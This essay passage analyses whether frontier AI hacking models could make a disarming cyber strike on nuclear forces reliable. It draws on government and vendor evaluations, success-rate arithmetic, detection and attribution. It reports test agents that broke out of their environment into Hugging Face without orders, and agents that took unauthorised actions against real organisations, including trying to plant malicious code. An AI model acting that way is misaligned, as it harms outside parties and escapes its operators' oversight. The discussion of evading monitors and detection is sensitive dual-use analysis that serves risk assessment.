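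Several other conditions favoured the models:

- The network had no security team watching it and nobody responding to incidents, human or AI.
- AISI had turned off a set of Windows protections, including one for login credentials, because they didn't work well inside the simulation.
- The software updates dated from before September 2026, so they were more than two months old when AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra.
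- OpenAI's cyber safeguards were switched off.

The last of these matters much less here than it does for judging what the public can do with a chatbot, because a government planning an attack on a nuclear rival would presumably use a model without them.

The models might also have done better with better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guiding them. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. The simulated network was small and had no real users or neglected old systems, which often let attackers in. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, it may have been more secure than many live company networks. It also had no cloud services, which AISI calls unusual for a company today. That might make it a slightly better model of a military network than of a commercial one, though AISI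 didn't design it to represent a military network.

Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks without human help. Breaking into some share of networks falls far short of the near-certainty a disarming strike requires, and Haigh was talking about ordinary companies.

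### From April to December

Before April 2026, no publicly released model had finished The Last Ones, a weakly defended network with planted flaws. By December, two models were solving a much better defended network in every completed run. According to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*, AISI says progress in 2026 exceeded its forecasts, which it kept raising during the year.

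Progress in between was uneven. By mid-year, GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 were nearly completing The Last Ones, as The Decoder reported from AISI's results. GPT-5.6 Sol then failed every attempt at Zero Energy, but the same company's next flagship model solved it every time. On a given network, the success rate can rise from zero to nearly 100% in one model generation.

Both sides of the dispute could misread this pattern. A sceptic who cited the 3-in-10 result from April would have been out of date by May. But GPT-6 Astra solved every completed run of Zero Energy and none of Irregular's Elite challenges, so a perfect score on one network doesn't make a model reliable against networks in general. The success rate depends on how capable the model is relative to the particular target, and nobody has published a test against anything like a nuclear command system.

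AISI also tracks how long a task, measured in human working time, a model can complete with 80% reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI cautions that it has only six tasks of eight hours or more, few human timings for those tasks, and few models to fit a curve to. Leaving out any one model moves the February estimate only between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the trend doesn't depend on any single model.

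This curve shows models managing longer tasks at a fixed 80% reliability. A strike planner with 300 targets needs to know how quickly reliability on one task rises from 80% to 99.98%, and the curve gives almost no information about that. Task length and reliability probably rise together, because a model that can do a day's work 80% of the time usually does an hour's work much more reliably. But it is hard to measure how much more reliably with a few runs per task.

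AISI has also had trouble keeping its tests hard enough for the models. It conceded that, at this pace, models may be able to solve a new range before it is finished. Solved ranges still give a lower bound on ability, but they can no longer show whether one model is better than another or where either would fail.

The attacker's advantage may not last long either. Haigh said that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed models by four to six months, and he expected open-weight models comparable to Astra during 2027. The Decoder's account of AISI's tests gives a gap of about seven months on The Last Ones. AISI's measurements of the gap ran to February, and it warned that they didn't predict whether open models would match the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made since. If they do, a state that could hack its rival in the spring might by autumn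 face a rival with comparable tools, both for attacking and for finding its own flaws.

### A success rate of what?

An AI system's hacking success rate depends heavily on the tasks it is tested on. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but that benchmark measures how well a model turns known vulnerabilities into working exploits, as SecurityWeek explains. The score therefore doesn't show whether the model can find vulnerabilities itself.

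The same model scored 39.0% on a version of ExploitBench rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, and 42.4% on a harder benchmark called ExploitGym, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post. ExploitBench was rebuilt because the original no longer distinguished between strong models. Recent flaws are also less likely to appear in a model's training data, so 39.0% may be closer to how the model would perform on flaws it hasn't seen.

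| Test | What counts as one try | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | a known flaw | 100% |
| ExploitBench, recent flaws | a flaw from the previous three months | 39% |
| FrontierCyber | a challenge on a real product | 38% |
| Irregular's attack scenarios | a multi-stage operation | 59% |
| Zero Energy | a run at one simulated network | 100% of completed runs |

None of these figures can be used as *q*, the per-target rate. A perfect exploit rate on known flaws applies only to systems that have such a flaw. If 40% of a rival's systems had a known flaw that the attacker could reach, a model with a 100% exploit rate would get into at most 40% of the systems that way.

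Zero Energy has a different gap, because it tests only the middle of an operation. Its models started with a foothold and stopped when they had the administrator's password data. A military attacker would also have to gain the foothold and, at the end, disable the system. If each of those three stages succeeded 90% of the time, the whole operation would succeed 73% of the time. To reach the 99.98% per target that the 300-target example requires, each stage would need to succeed about 99.994% of the time, or fail about once in 17,500 attempts.

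There is even less data from live operations. More AI-assisted attacks were reported to the NCSC in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, but calculating a success rate would also require a count of failed attempts. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reported that the NCSC said the attackers were using known weaknesses and that the change was in speed, persistence and cost.

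## Can repeated attempts raise a partial success rate to near-certainty?

An attacker who can keep trying doesn't need a high success rate on any one try. If each try at a target succeeds with probability *p* and the tries are independent, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The per-target success rate is therefore:

*q* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

AISI reports that Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 3 of its first 10 runs, so *p* is about 30%. At that rate, the chance of at least one success is 83% after five tries and 99% after 13. Reaching the success rate required in the 300-target example takes 25 tries at each target.

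| Success rate per try | Tries for 99% against one target | Tries per target for 95% confidence against all 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90 | 170 |
| 10% | 44 | 83 |
| 30% | 13 | 25 |
| 60% | 6 | 10 |
| 90% | 2 | 4 |

Adding targets barely raises the number of tries each one needs. At a 30% success rate per try, going from 300 targets to 1,000 raises it from 25 to 28. The reason is that each dollar spent on independent tries cuts the logarithm of the failure probability by the same amount, according to *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning* (2026), a paper on spending a fixed budget on AI problem-solving. At 30% per try, every 13 tries divide the remaining chance of failure by about 100, so getting from 99% to 99.99% costs no more than getting to 99%. Missile planners can't approach certainty this easily, because warheads aimed at the same silo interfere with one another.

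Ten runs give only a rough estimate of *p*. Three successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the number of tries needed could be as low as 9 or as high as about 125.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run in Zero Energy cost $168, so 25 runs at each of 300 targets would cost roughly $1.3 million. At GPT-6 Astra's $429 per run, they would cost about $3.2 million. An attacker who stopped at the first success would need an average of 3.3 runs per target, or about $170,000 in total with GPT-6.2 Astra.

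These cost estimates combine one model's success rate on one network with another model's costs on a different network. They also leave out staff and any practice equipment. But even if the true costs were 100 times higher, the larger estimate would come to about $320 million, which a nuclear-armed state could afford.

### Why practice on a copy helps

How much repetition helps depends largely on whether the attacker makes the attempts offline, on its own copy of the system, or live, on the real target. The defender doesn't see offline attempts, so the attacker can make hundreds of them. A defender who notices a live attempt may change the system or raise the alarm, making the next attempt less likely to succeed.

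The attacker also needs only one offline success per target, because the method can then be reused. Irregular reported something close to this in its tests of GPT-6 Astra on real products. The database flaw the model found was present in several release lines, including the latest. In the phone challenge, the model checked its method on its own data before applying it to the target. If the copy of the target is faithful enough, all 25 tries happen beforehand and the live operation needs only one try.

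Offline, the attacker can also check whether a try worked. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, an AISI study, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let models submit answers repeatedly and, in some runs, told them whether each answer was right. On a set of hard academic questions, resubmitting raised the success rate by 25 percentage points with this feedback and 9 points without it. The feedback made no significant difference on three of the other four benchmarks. Hacking agents may need such feedback more. In Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, a study with the cloud-security company Wiz, agents without a clear sign of success tended to report false positives and exaggerate minor findings.

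An attacker could even do better than the formula predicts by giving later runs the findings from failed ones. But such information can also mislead. When Irregular and Wiz gave an agent partial findings from a real security incident, it spent an hour and about 500 actions on them without finding the cause. A human who searched more widely found it in about five minutes.

All of this requires a copy of the target system. An attacker can buy commercial software, but would have to steal or reconstruct a command system that a rival's military had built for itself.

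### How an average hides the targets that never fall

Irregular and Wiz tested three AI models from 2025 on ten website break-ins modelled on real incidents. In three of the challenges, models succeeded in 30% to 60% of runs. Their article counts these as solved, because four or five runs at around $2 each would probably be enough. That makes sense for criminals, who can move on to another victim if they fail. But at a 30% success rate, all five runs would fail 17% of the time, so a disarming strike on 300 targets would leave about 50 intact.

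More runs would fix that if every target could eventually be hacked, but no model solved the tenth challenge in any run. The solution was in a public source that the agents never consulted. Switching models didn't help either, since all three, from different companies, solved the same nine. Repetition can't overcome an omission that every run shares, but it can overcome bad luck. In one partially solved challenge, a run failed because the agent's list of guesses happened to lack the right one, and a fresh run might well include it.

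An average success rate can't distinguish the two. Suppose each try has a 50% chance against 90% of the targets and no chance against the other 10%. The average is 45%, and a planner who put that number into the formula would expect almost total success after 20 tries. In fact a tenth of the targets would never fall:

| Tries per target | Survivors out of 300, if every target had the average rate | Survivors out of 300, given the real mix |
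|---|---|---|
| 1 | 165 | 165 |
| 5 | 15 | 38 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 30 |
| 20 | 0.002 | 30 |

The planner would believe the chance of hacking every target was 99.8%, when it was zero. Differences in difficulty between targets always make the estimate too high, because the easy targets fall in the first few rounds and later tries go to the remaining ones, which have worse-than-average odds.

Even a very small share of impossible targets would make the plan likely to fail. If one system in 300 were out of reach on average, a given set of 300 would have only a 37% chance of containing none.

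Irregular's results on whole attack scenarios seem to show this mix on a small scale. GPT-6 Astra had an average success rate of 59% across ten scenarios but never solved one of them, so it must have averaged about 66% on the other nine. Repeated attempts would quickly raise that rate to near-certainty. They would help with the unsolved scenario only if it was very hard rather than impossible.

Chance could also explain the unsolved scenario, depending on how many tries the model had, which Irregular doesn't report. If all ten scenarios had a 59% success rate, five tries at each would leave at least one unsolved about 11% of the time, while ten tries would do so only about 0.1% of the time. Ten scenarios are also too few to estimate how common such cases are, since one failure in ten is compatible with a true share anywhere from under 1% to over 40%.

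Results were similarly uneven on Irregular's small, well-defined tasks. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of the 22 at least once. The two it never solved must have been in the evading-detection category, the only one where it scored below 100%.

McFadyen and colleagues ran a larger test, though not on hacking. They compared using a fixed token budget for one long run with splitting it across ten shorter ones. On TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, one long run solved 66% of tasks on average and ten short runs together solved 72%. Even if each short run had solved only 30%, ten independent tries at equally difficult tasks would have solved 97%. So the failures must have been concentrated in particular tasks.

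Each short run had only a tenth of the tokens, which may have been too few for some of those tasks. But the gain was small on all three benchmarks where a model has to work step by step in an environment, as a hacker does. On two question-answering benchmarks, splitting the budget added 19 and 28 points. Newer models also tended to gain less from splitting, and on a set of mathematics problems three of them did worse with ten short runs than with one long one.

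### Longer runs or more of them?

An attacker with money can therefore buy more or longer attempts. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published with Irregular in March 2026, tested models on hacking tasks with budgets of up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the tokens used, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. This means even modest gains on hard tasks require exponentially larger budgets.

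In AISI's illustration, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of a little over five percentage points per doubling. If that trend continued, which nobody has tested, reaching 99.98% would take about 13 more doublings, or some 8,000 times as many tokens. Repeating the 50-million-token run 25 times would reach that rate with 25 times as many tokens, if each run had a 30% chance of success even after earlier failures.

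If each try had a 5% chance of success against every target, 170 runs of 2 million tokens would meet the 300-target standard with about a quarter as many tokens per target as 25 long runs. But the 5% is an average over many tasks, and some of them may be impossible on so small a budget. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. In AISI's follow-up study, *More compute, more capability*, no model finished The Last Ones on less than 30 million, so any number of 2-million-token runs at that network would presumably have failed.

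Making runs longer also eventually stops being worthwhile. AISI and Irregular measured the cost per success, the total spent on all attempts divided by the number that succeed. It falls at first as the budget grows, because few short runs succeed. It later rises because the extra tokens mostly prolong runs in which the model has already made a fatal error, followed a fruitless path or met a problem it can't solve. Starting afresh may help after an error or a fruitless path, but not when the model can't solve the problem. On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview's progress levelled off before the 100-million-token limit, though not every run completed the attack, so further gains there would have to come from fresh starts or a better model.

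It therefore makes sense to raise the budget until an attempt has some real chance of succeeding, and then repeat the attempt. AISI's runs on the 50-million-token budget cost about $10 on average and never more than $60.

Much harder targets would cost more to attack, because the number of tokens a model needs grows with the time a skilled person would take. In AISI's data on hacking and software tasks, an hour of human work corresponds to millions of tokens and a week to billions. If each attempt on a nuclear command system took 100 billion tokens, it would cost about $230,000 at Zero Energy's price per token, and 25 attempts at each of 300 targets would cost about $1.7 billion. A great power could pay that. It is much less clear that any present model could use 100 billion tokens productively, since the largest budget AISI mentions is 1 billion, in a test where models rebuild existing software.

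Repetition also makes weaker models more useful. Albert Ziegler, head of AI at the security company XBOW, told CyberScoop that cheaper models can be given more time and "leapfrog the big frontier model". XBOW has a commercial interest in the subject, but the claim is consistent with the arithmetic of repeated attempts if the cheaper model has some chance of breaking the target. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that success on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, rose with spending, but more expensive runs on a benchmark of defensive work didn't necessarily score higher. If this pattern held more widely, extra money would help attackers more reliably than defenders.

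### Hard targets and impossible ones

McFadyen and colleagues distinguish reach from reliability. A task is within a model's reach if the model solves it in at least two independent runs, and reliability is the share of runs that succeed on the tasks within reach. The formula for repeated tries applies only to reliability. An attacker can raise a 30% success rate on a target to 99.98% by repeating the attack, but needs a larger budget or a better model to attack a target that is out of reach.

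Many targets that look impossible in tests are only hard. Models needed more than 10 million tokens to solve 8% of AISI's tasks, which would have counted as unsolvable under a smaller limit. All ten models in the AISI study were still improving on its 71 short hacking tasks when they reached the 50-million-token cap, so they might have solved some of the remaining tasks in a longer run. GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy, which GPT-5.6 Sol had failed to solve, and one of Irregular's scenarios that no earlier OpenAI model had solved. After the Zero Energy result, AISI wrote that it saw "no evidence to suggest that this acceleration in cyber capabilities will slow down", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

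However, most hacking tests are solvable by design. Their builders plant a flaw, and in the study by Irregular and Wiz an experienced human tester solved every challenge before the models tried it. A real system may have no flaw that the attacker can reach, and then neither more tokens nor a better model will help. Irregular's challenges on real products come closest to that situation, and GPT-6 Astra left most of them unsolved. AISI also found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test, though an attacker could get round this by running both.

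A planner can use offline attempts to learn which kind of target it faces, up to a point. In the example where 10% of targets are impossible, a target that has survived ten tries has a 99% chance of being one of them. Telling an impossible target from a very hard one takes many more tries. Even after 300 failures in a row, the planner can conclude only that the success rate is probably below 1%.

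At a 1% chance of success per try, an attacker would need 864 tries per target to meet the 300-target standard, or about $145,000 per target at Zero Energy's median cost. The same spending would fail against a target with no reachable flaw.

The planner also cannot rule out impossible targets by practising on similar systems. The 300-target example requires that fewer than one system in 5,800 be out of reach. To be 95% confident of that, an attacker would have to break into about 17,500 different systems without failing once. The alternative is to obtain a faithful copy of each of the 300 targets and keep trying until the attacker has broken into every copy.

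## What does the risk of being detected do to repeated attempts?

An attacker can fail as often as it likes when practising on its own copy of a system, but each failure on the real system gives the defender a chance to notice. Each attempt on the real system succeeds with probability *p*. If it fails, the defender notices with probability *d*, the detection rate, so the chance that an attempt fails and is noticed is *d*(1 − *p*). If the failure goes unnoticed, the attacker can try again.

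If a single alarm ends the whole campaign, only the first two outcomes are final. The chance of succeeding before the defender notices is therefore the first outcome's share of the two:

*S* = *p* / (*p* + *d*(1 − *p*))

Suppose each try succeeds 30% of the time and the defender notices one failure in ten. The attacker then has a 73% chance of getting into one target within five tries without raising an alarm, and more tries can't raise that chance above 81%. The chance of getting into ten targets without an alarm is at most 12%. If the defender never noticed failures, 13 tries would give the attacker a 99% chance against a single target.

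This table keeps the 30% success rate and varies how much the defender notices:

| Share of failed tries the defender notices | One target | Ten targets | All 300 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 12% | practically zero |
| 1% | 98% | 79% | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 99.8% | 98% | 50% |
| 0.01% | 99.98% | 99.8% | 93% |

The last column falls so fast because, at a 30% success rate, an attacker fails about 2.3 times for every success. Getting into 300 targets takes about 700 failed tries on average, and the defender has to miss all of them. For a 95% chance of that, the defender's chance of noticing any one failure can be no more than about 1 in 14,000.

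Raising *p* helps the attacker more than making extra tries. At 90% per try, the campaign involves about 33 failures, and the attacker can tolerate a 1-in-650 chance of the defender noticing each one. At 99%, it involves about three failures, and the attacker can tolerate a 1-in-60 chance. Offline practice therefore reduces the number of live failures as well as helping the attacker find a method that works. An attacker with faithful copies of all 300 systems might get close to 99%. Without them, at least some of its failures will happen where the defender can see them.

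The formula overstates the attacker's chances because it assumes that the defender never notices a successful break-in. Even an attacker that never failed would have to break in 300 times. For 95% confidence that none of these break-ins raises an alarm, each would need to have less than about a 1 in 5,800 chance of raising one.

### Staying hidden after getting in

Breaking in early also risks detection, because the targets have to fail together and the first foothold must stay secret until the last one is ready. Suppose the attacker holds 300 footholds, and the defender has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding each one on any given day. A single foothold has a 99.7% chance of staying hidden for 30 days, but the chance that all 300 do is 0.9999^(300 × 30), or 41%.

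The attacker could raise that to 95% by cutting the daily chance of discovery to about 1 in 175,000 per foothold. A shorter wait would also help. At the original odds, all 300 footholds would stay hidden for a single day 97% of the time, but over a year the defender would find about 11 of them.

Speed can therefore substitute for stealth, and AI has improved most visibly in speed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run at Zero Energy took 15.4 hours. The NCSC warned in July 2026 that activities that once took weeks can now take minutes, leaving defenders less time to detect and contain them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense*. But the attacker has to wait for the slowest target. If 299 systems took a day to enter and the last took a month, the attacker would have to hide 299 footholds for most of that month.

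Human hackers have stayed hidden in networks for years. Volt Typhoon is a hacking group that the US government links to the Chinese state. In February 2024, the American cyber defence agency CISA and its partners reported that the group had kept access to some critical infrastructure networks for at least five years. The agencies judged that it was preparing to disrupt that infrastructure in a crisis or war.

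This is the best real-world evidence that a state can hold footholds in a rival's systems for a long time, but it doesn't show that a state could hold hundreds without losing any. If each foothold had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being discovered each day, a single one would have an 83% chance of surviving five years, but three hundred would lead to about 55 discoveries over the same period. We would expect to find a few intruders who have been present for years even if defenders catch many others much sooner. The public record can also make hiding look harder than it is, because it leaves out any group that nobody has found.

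AI agents can also go unnoticed for months, at least by the company running them. OpenAI's agents accessed a portal of Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, in June 2026, and OpenAI learned of it only in August. A military attacker would watch its own agents closely, so the delay that matters is how long the defender takes to notice them.

### How well AI attackers avoid notice in tests

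Few tests measure evasion. Irregular is an exception, and its result is the strongest single figure for the sceptics' case. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on both network attack and exploitation, up from 94% and 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored 52% on evasion, only one point higher than Sol, so its gains in hacking evidently didn't carry over to evasion.

The whole suite had only 22 tasks, so the evasion category was small, and different tasks might have shown a gain. The 52% is the share of well-defined exercises that the model completed, not a detection rate. But if an attacker did have a 52% chance of evading notice at each live target, it would have only about a 0.1% chance of evading notice at ten in a row.

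AISI's main ranges can't show how detection affects repeated attempts, because they have no security team to end a run when an alarm goes off. AISI said, in a passage Mathur quotes, that a real attacker would first have to get in and then "avoid or outpace" any active security team.

Peter Haigh of the NCSC was right that tests without defenders don't show a model evading a capable security team, but they don't show that the team would catch it either.

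*Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise in which AISI tested AI models against more realistic defences, using a staging copy of its own research platform with the same detection systems as the real one. The models started with an ordinary researcher's access, and one of them found a way to reach other users' data at a cost of under £150. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agents' activity, but a more advanced monitoring system flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to obtain credentials and unexpected network traffic.

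The difference between the two systems matters more to a planner than either result alone. The detection rate against the same intruder ranged from zero to substantial, depending on which system the defender had installed. AISI gave no percentage for the better system, and an alert does little to stop an attack unless someone acts on it. Still, an attacker planning for 300 targets would have to assume that some had the better system.

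Active defenders can also lower the success rate. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) set attacking agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 against AI defenders on two cyber ranges, one modelled on a company and the other on a military organisation. The defender had a 30-minute head start to strengthen the network, and each session lasted about six hours. The attackers compromised the company range in all ten experiments. On the military range, all ten ended in a successful defence or a stalemate.

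The military defenders won all ten sessions, but the range may explain this more than the defence does. In the team's earlier work, an unopposed AI attacker needed about 48 hours in total to take over a military range, compared with 4 hours for a company one, so six hours may have been too short. Balassone and colleagues argue that longer sessions would have changed nothing, because the attackers had run out of options and were repeating the same scans well before the end. Ten failures are also compatible with a true success rate for the attackers as high as about 26%. The lead researchers work for Alias Robotics, which sells AI security systems. Claude Opus 4.6 is also well behind the models that solved Zero Energy.

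In the same team's earlier experiments, AI defenders cut attackers' success rates by 0 to 55%. A 55% cut would lower a 30% success rate to about 14%. If the detection rate stayed at 10%, the chance of getting into one target without setting off an alarm would then fall from 81% to 61%.

### How long real defenders took

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were trying to solve a hacking benchmark, and nobody had ordered the attack. The incident provides the most detailed public record of how quickly defenders notice an AI intruder. The dates come from OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

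| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees agents using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | A second alert leads staff to a serious compromise of an internal system, which they take offline |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again, through a different flaw |
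| 11 July | Agents enter Hugging Face's production systems |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity in its own network |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects that activity to Hugging Face |

Hugging Face, the target, caught the intruders within about two days, over a weekend, when its AI-assisted monitoring connected several signals. OpenAI, by contrast, had warnings for about seven weeks before the break-in and didn't stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

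Detection within two days would be fast compared with Volt Typhoon's intrusions, and it would leave far too little time for an attacker who needs a month to get into all its targets. If each target's defenders independently had even a 50% chance of finding an intruder within two days, ten intrusions would all go undetected for that long only about once in a thousand attempts.

But two days may be too slow against an attacker who needs only a few hours. The programmer Simon Willison notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that the agents gained administrator control over several of Hugging Face's server clusters in under 13 hours. If the agents had meant to shut those servers down, the defenders would have learned of the attack only when the servers went down. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on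 any day of the week.

The attack also involved 17,613 recorded actions over about four and a half days, by the blogger Philipp Dubach's count in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. Each action could give the intruder away, so even a tiny chance of detection per action can add up to a large one over the whole campaign. If the defender had a 1 in 10,000 chance of noticing any one action, a campaign of that size would go unnoticed only 17% of the time. For the whole campaign to have a 1 in 14,000 chance of discovery, the chance per action would have to be about 1 in 240 million.

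That calculation treats actions as independent, and some of the 17,613 actions took place on outside systems that Hugging Face wasn't watching. The agents were also trying to pass a test and had little reason to limit how many actions they took. A state's hackers would presumably do far less on each target and do it more carefully, but they would still have to do it 300 times.

A similar delay occurred at AISI that same month. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of 122 test runs took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations between 25 and 28 July. AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic on 28 July, up to three days after the first of these actions, and staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. AISI is now adding real-time monitoring of its tests. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software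 project. That agent's traffic had set off AISI's alert, but the code stayed out because a human maintainer of the project refused to accept it.

Defenders can also learn of an attack from someone else. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, reported that attackers who seemed to be after money had probed its public systems since early May, relying heavily on AI agents. METR learned from a tip-off that it was a target. A disarming strike would involve many more people and much more preparation than a criminal campaign, and the other side's intelligence services would be looking for signs of it. The detection rate in the formula should therefore include the chance of discovery through informants, intercepted messages or the attacker's own mistakes. Even a model that was never detected on the network would reduce only part of that rate.

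### If the defender ignores an alarm

The arithmetic so far assumes that one alarm ends all further attempts, but real alarms often don't. At OpenAI, for example, responders investigated an alarm, traced the activity to a hacking test, and decided on 27 June that the test could continue. Their mistake was reasonable, because a hacking test is supposed to look like hacking.

Only alarms that defenders don't dismiss count toward *d*. In the case with a 10% detection rate, a campaign against 300 targets would set off about 70 alarms. If defenders dismissed 95% of them, the attacker's chance of finishing would rise from practically zero to about 3%. If they dismissed 99%, it would be 50%. For the attacker to have a 95% chance of finishing, defenders would have to dismiss all but about one alarm in 1,400.

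Defenders might also take an alarm seriously but treat it as a local problem, securing that one system while the campaign continued elsewhere. With the same 30% success rate and 10% detection rate, 19% of the targets, or about 57 of the 300, would survive this way. That would ruin a disarming strike, though it might be acceptable to an attacker that only wanted to limit damage. At a 1% detection rate, about seven would survive.

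Even a local response may not secure the system. OpenAI took the compromised system offline on 5 July and spent the next day closing the flaws, but the agents found another way out on 8 July, so the alarm delayed them by a few days. Defenders who know about one intrusion method don't necessarily know about the next, and AI can look for the next one quickly.

Defenders probably need several alarms before they see a pattern. Suppose they notice 1% of failures, and a full campaign produces about seven alarms on average. The attacker has about an 18% chance of finishing before being discovered if five alarms are enough to reveal the campaign, and about an 83% chance if it takes ten. The attacker's chances therefore depend heavily on whether the people guarding different parts of a nuclear force share what they see. Hugging Face caught its intruders by connecting signals that might have looked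 unimportant separately. That would be harder for a state whose army, navy and air force each kept quiet about their own incidents.

The volume of ordinary attacks could make a pattern of repeated attempts harder to see. According to O Liberal's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*, the NCSC has observed a significant rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026 and warned that their volume, intensity and duration could overwhelm organisations. The NCSC had earlier forecast that AI would make threats harder to identify and track unless defenders got effective AI help. Its planned response, Cyber Shield, would use AI agents to share information between organisations and contain attackers in real time, but it doesn't exist yet.

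A nuclear command network with no connection to the internet should see little of the background traffic, including criminals' scans, that reaches company websites. Alarms there are rare, and operators have fewer innocent explanations for them. Background traffic gives an attacker the most cover on civilian networks that nuclear forces also depend on, such as commercial telecommunications.

### If the defender misreads it

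Defenders who take an alarm seriously still have to work out who is responsible and why. Hugging Face reported the intrusion into its systems to the police without knowing who had carried it out. Willison notes that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the attack on the day of the disclosure, but realised only four days later that its own agents were responsible. This delay occurred even though the two companies were cooperating and OpenAI held the agents' records.

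Analysts usually identify state hackers by their habits, but AI may make those habits less informative. Balassone and colleagues had their agents imitate five known groups linked to Russia, China and North Korea. In the experiments where the attackers took over the company network, between 55% and 80% of the techniques they used matched the imitated group's documented profile. The imitations were imperfect, and the researchers didn't ask intelligence analysts to judge them. But the results give an attacker a reason to hope that the defender will blame someone else.

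Misattribution could also make a crisis worse. Bruce Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, asked readers to imagine the attack coming from a Chinese company's model, and wrote that it "would be an international crisis". The technical facts would have been the same. A government that already fears an attack from a particular rival will tend to blame that rival for an intrusion, even if criminals carried it out.

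A government that discovers an intrusion may find it harder to tell why the intruder was there than who it was. Spies and saboteurs both need a hidden foothold, and they look much alike until the saboteur acts. Nuclear powers spy on each other all the time, so a government might reasonably treat the intrusion as espionage. Even when American agencies concluded that Volt Typhoon's purpose was disruption, the public response was to warn network operators and remove the intruders. Nothing in the public record suggests that the United States put its nuclear forces on alert. But Volt Typhoon's victims were mainly civilian operators, and a government would find a foothold in its launch system much harder to tolerate, so it would be optimistic for an attacker to infer from this case that rivals tolerate a good deal of hostile preparation.

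### If the alarm changes what both sides do next

Once the attacker realises that the defender has noticed, it can withdraw, carry on or strike at once with whatever access it has. The option to withdraw is an advantage over a missile attack, which can't be called off halfway. A discovered hacker can deny everything and try again next year. In the table, a detection rate of 0.1% gave a 50% chance of getting into all 300 targets. Two independent campaigns with those odds would have a 75% chance of at least one success. That figure doesn't hold if the first discovery makes the defender rebuild its networks or look harder, as defenders usually do after finding an intruder.

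Striking as soon as the alarm sounds would achieve little if it sounds early. An attacker working through the targets one by one would hold on average only *p*/(*d*(1 − *p*)) of them at the first alarm. With a 30% success rate (*p*) and a 10% detection rate (*d*), that is about four of the 300, and with a 1% detection rate it is 43. Working on many targets in parallel would change these numbers but wouldn't give the attacker all 300. Still, an attacker that expected its rival to retaliate for the preparations alone might feel that waiting had become more dangerous than striking. The same pressure could lead a leader who fears an imminent attack to accept a strike she knows is incomplete.

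A government that suspects preparations for a first strike can disperse its mobile launchers and send more submarines to sea. It can also change codes, disconnect networks or move to backup command posts. Each step puts targets out of the attacker's reach or shuts it out of systems it had already entered. An alarm can therefore defeat the plan without revealing it, if the defender becomes cautious enough to take these steps.

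Detection might provoke nuclear retaliation as well as make the defender more cautious. The United States wrote in its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review that it could consider using nuclear weapons in response to significant non-nuclear attacks on its nuclear forces or on their command and warning systems. Russia's 2020 statement of nuclear policy listed among its conditions for nuclear use an attack on sites whose loss would undermine its nuclear response. Neither document makes clear whether a hidden foothold that has done no damage yet would count as such an attack. An attacker would have to guess, and a wrong guess could bring on the retaliation the attacker was trying to prevent.

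## Do shared software and shared flaws make many targets fall together?

If targets fail independently, the chance of disabling all of them is *q^N*, which falls steeply as targets are added. Shared software often undermines that independence, because an attacker who finds a flaw in a program may be able to use it to disable every system that runs the program. With 100 targets and a 90% chance against each, the attacker's chance of disabling all of them is 0.003% if the outcomes are independent and 90% if they all depend on whether one method works.

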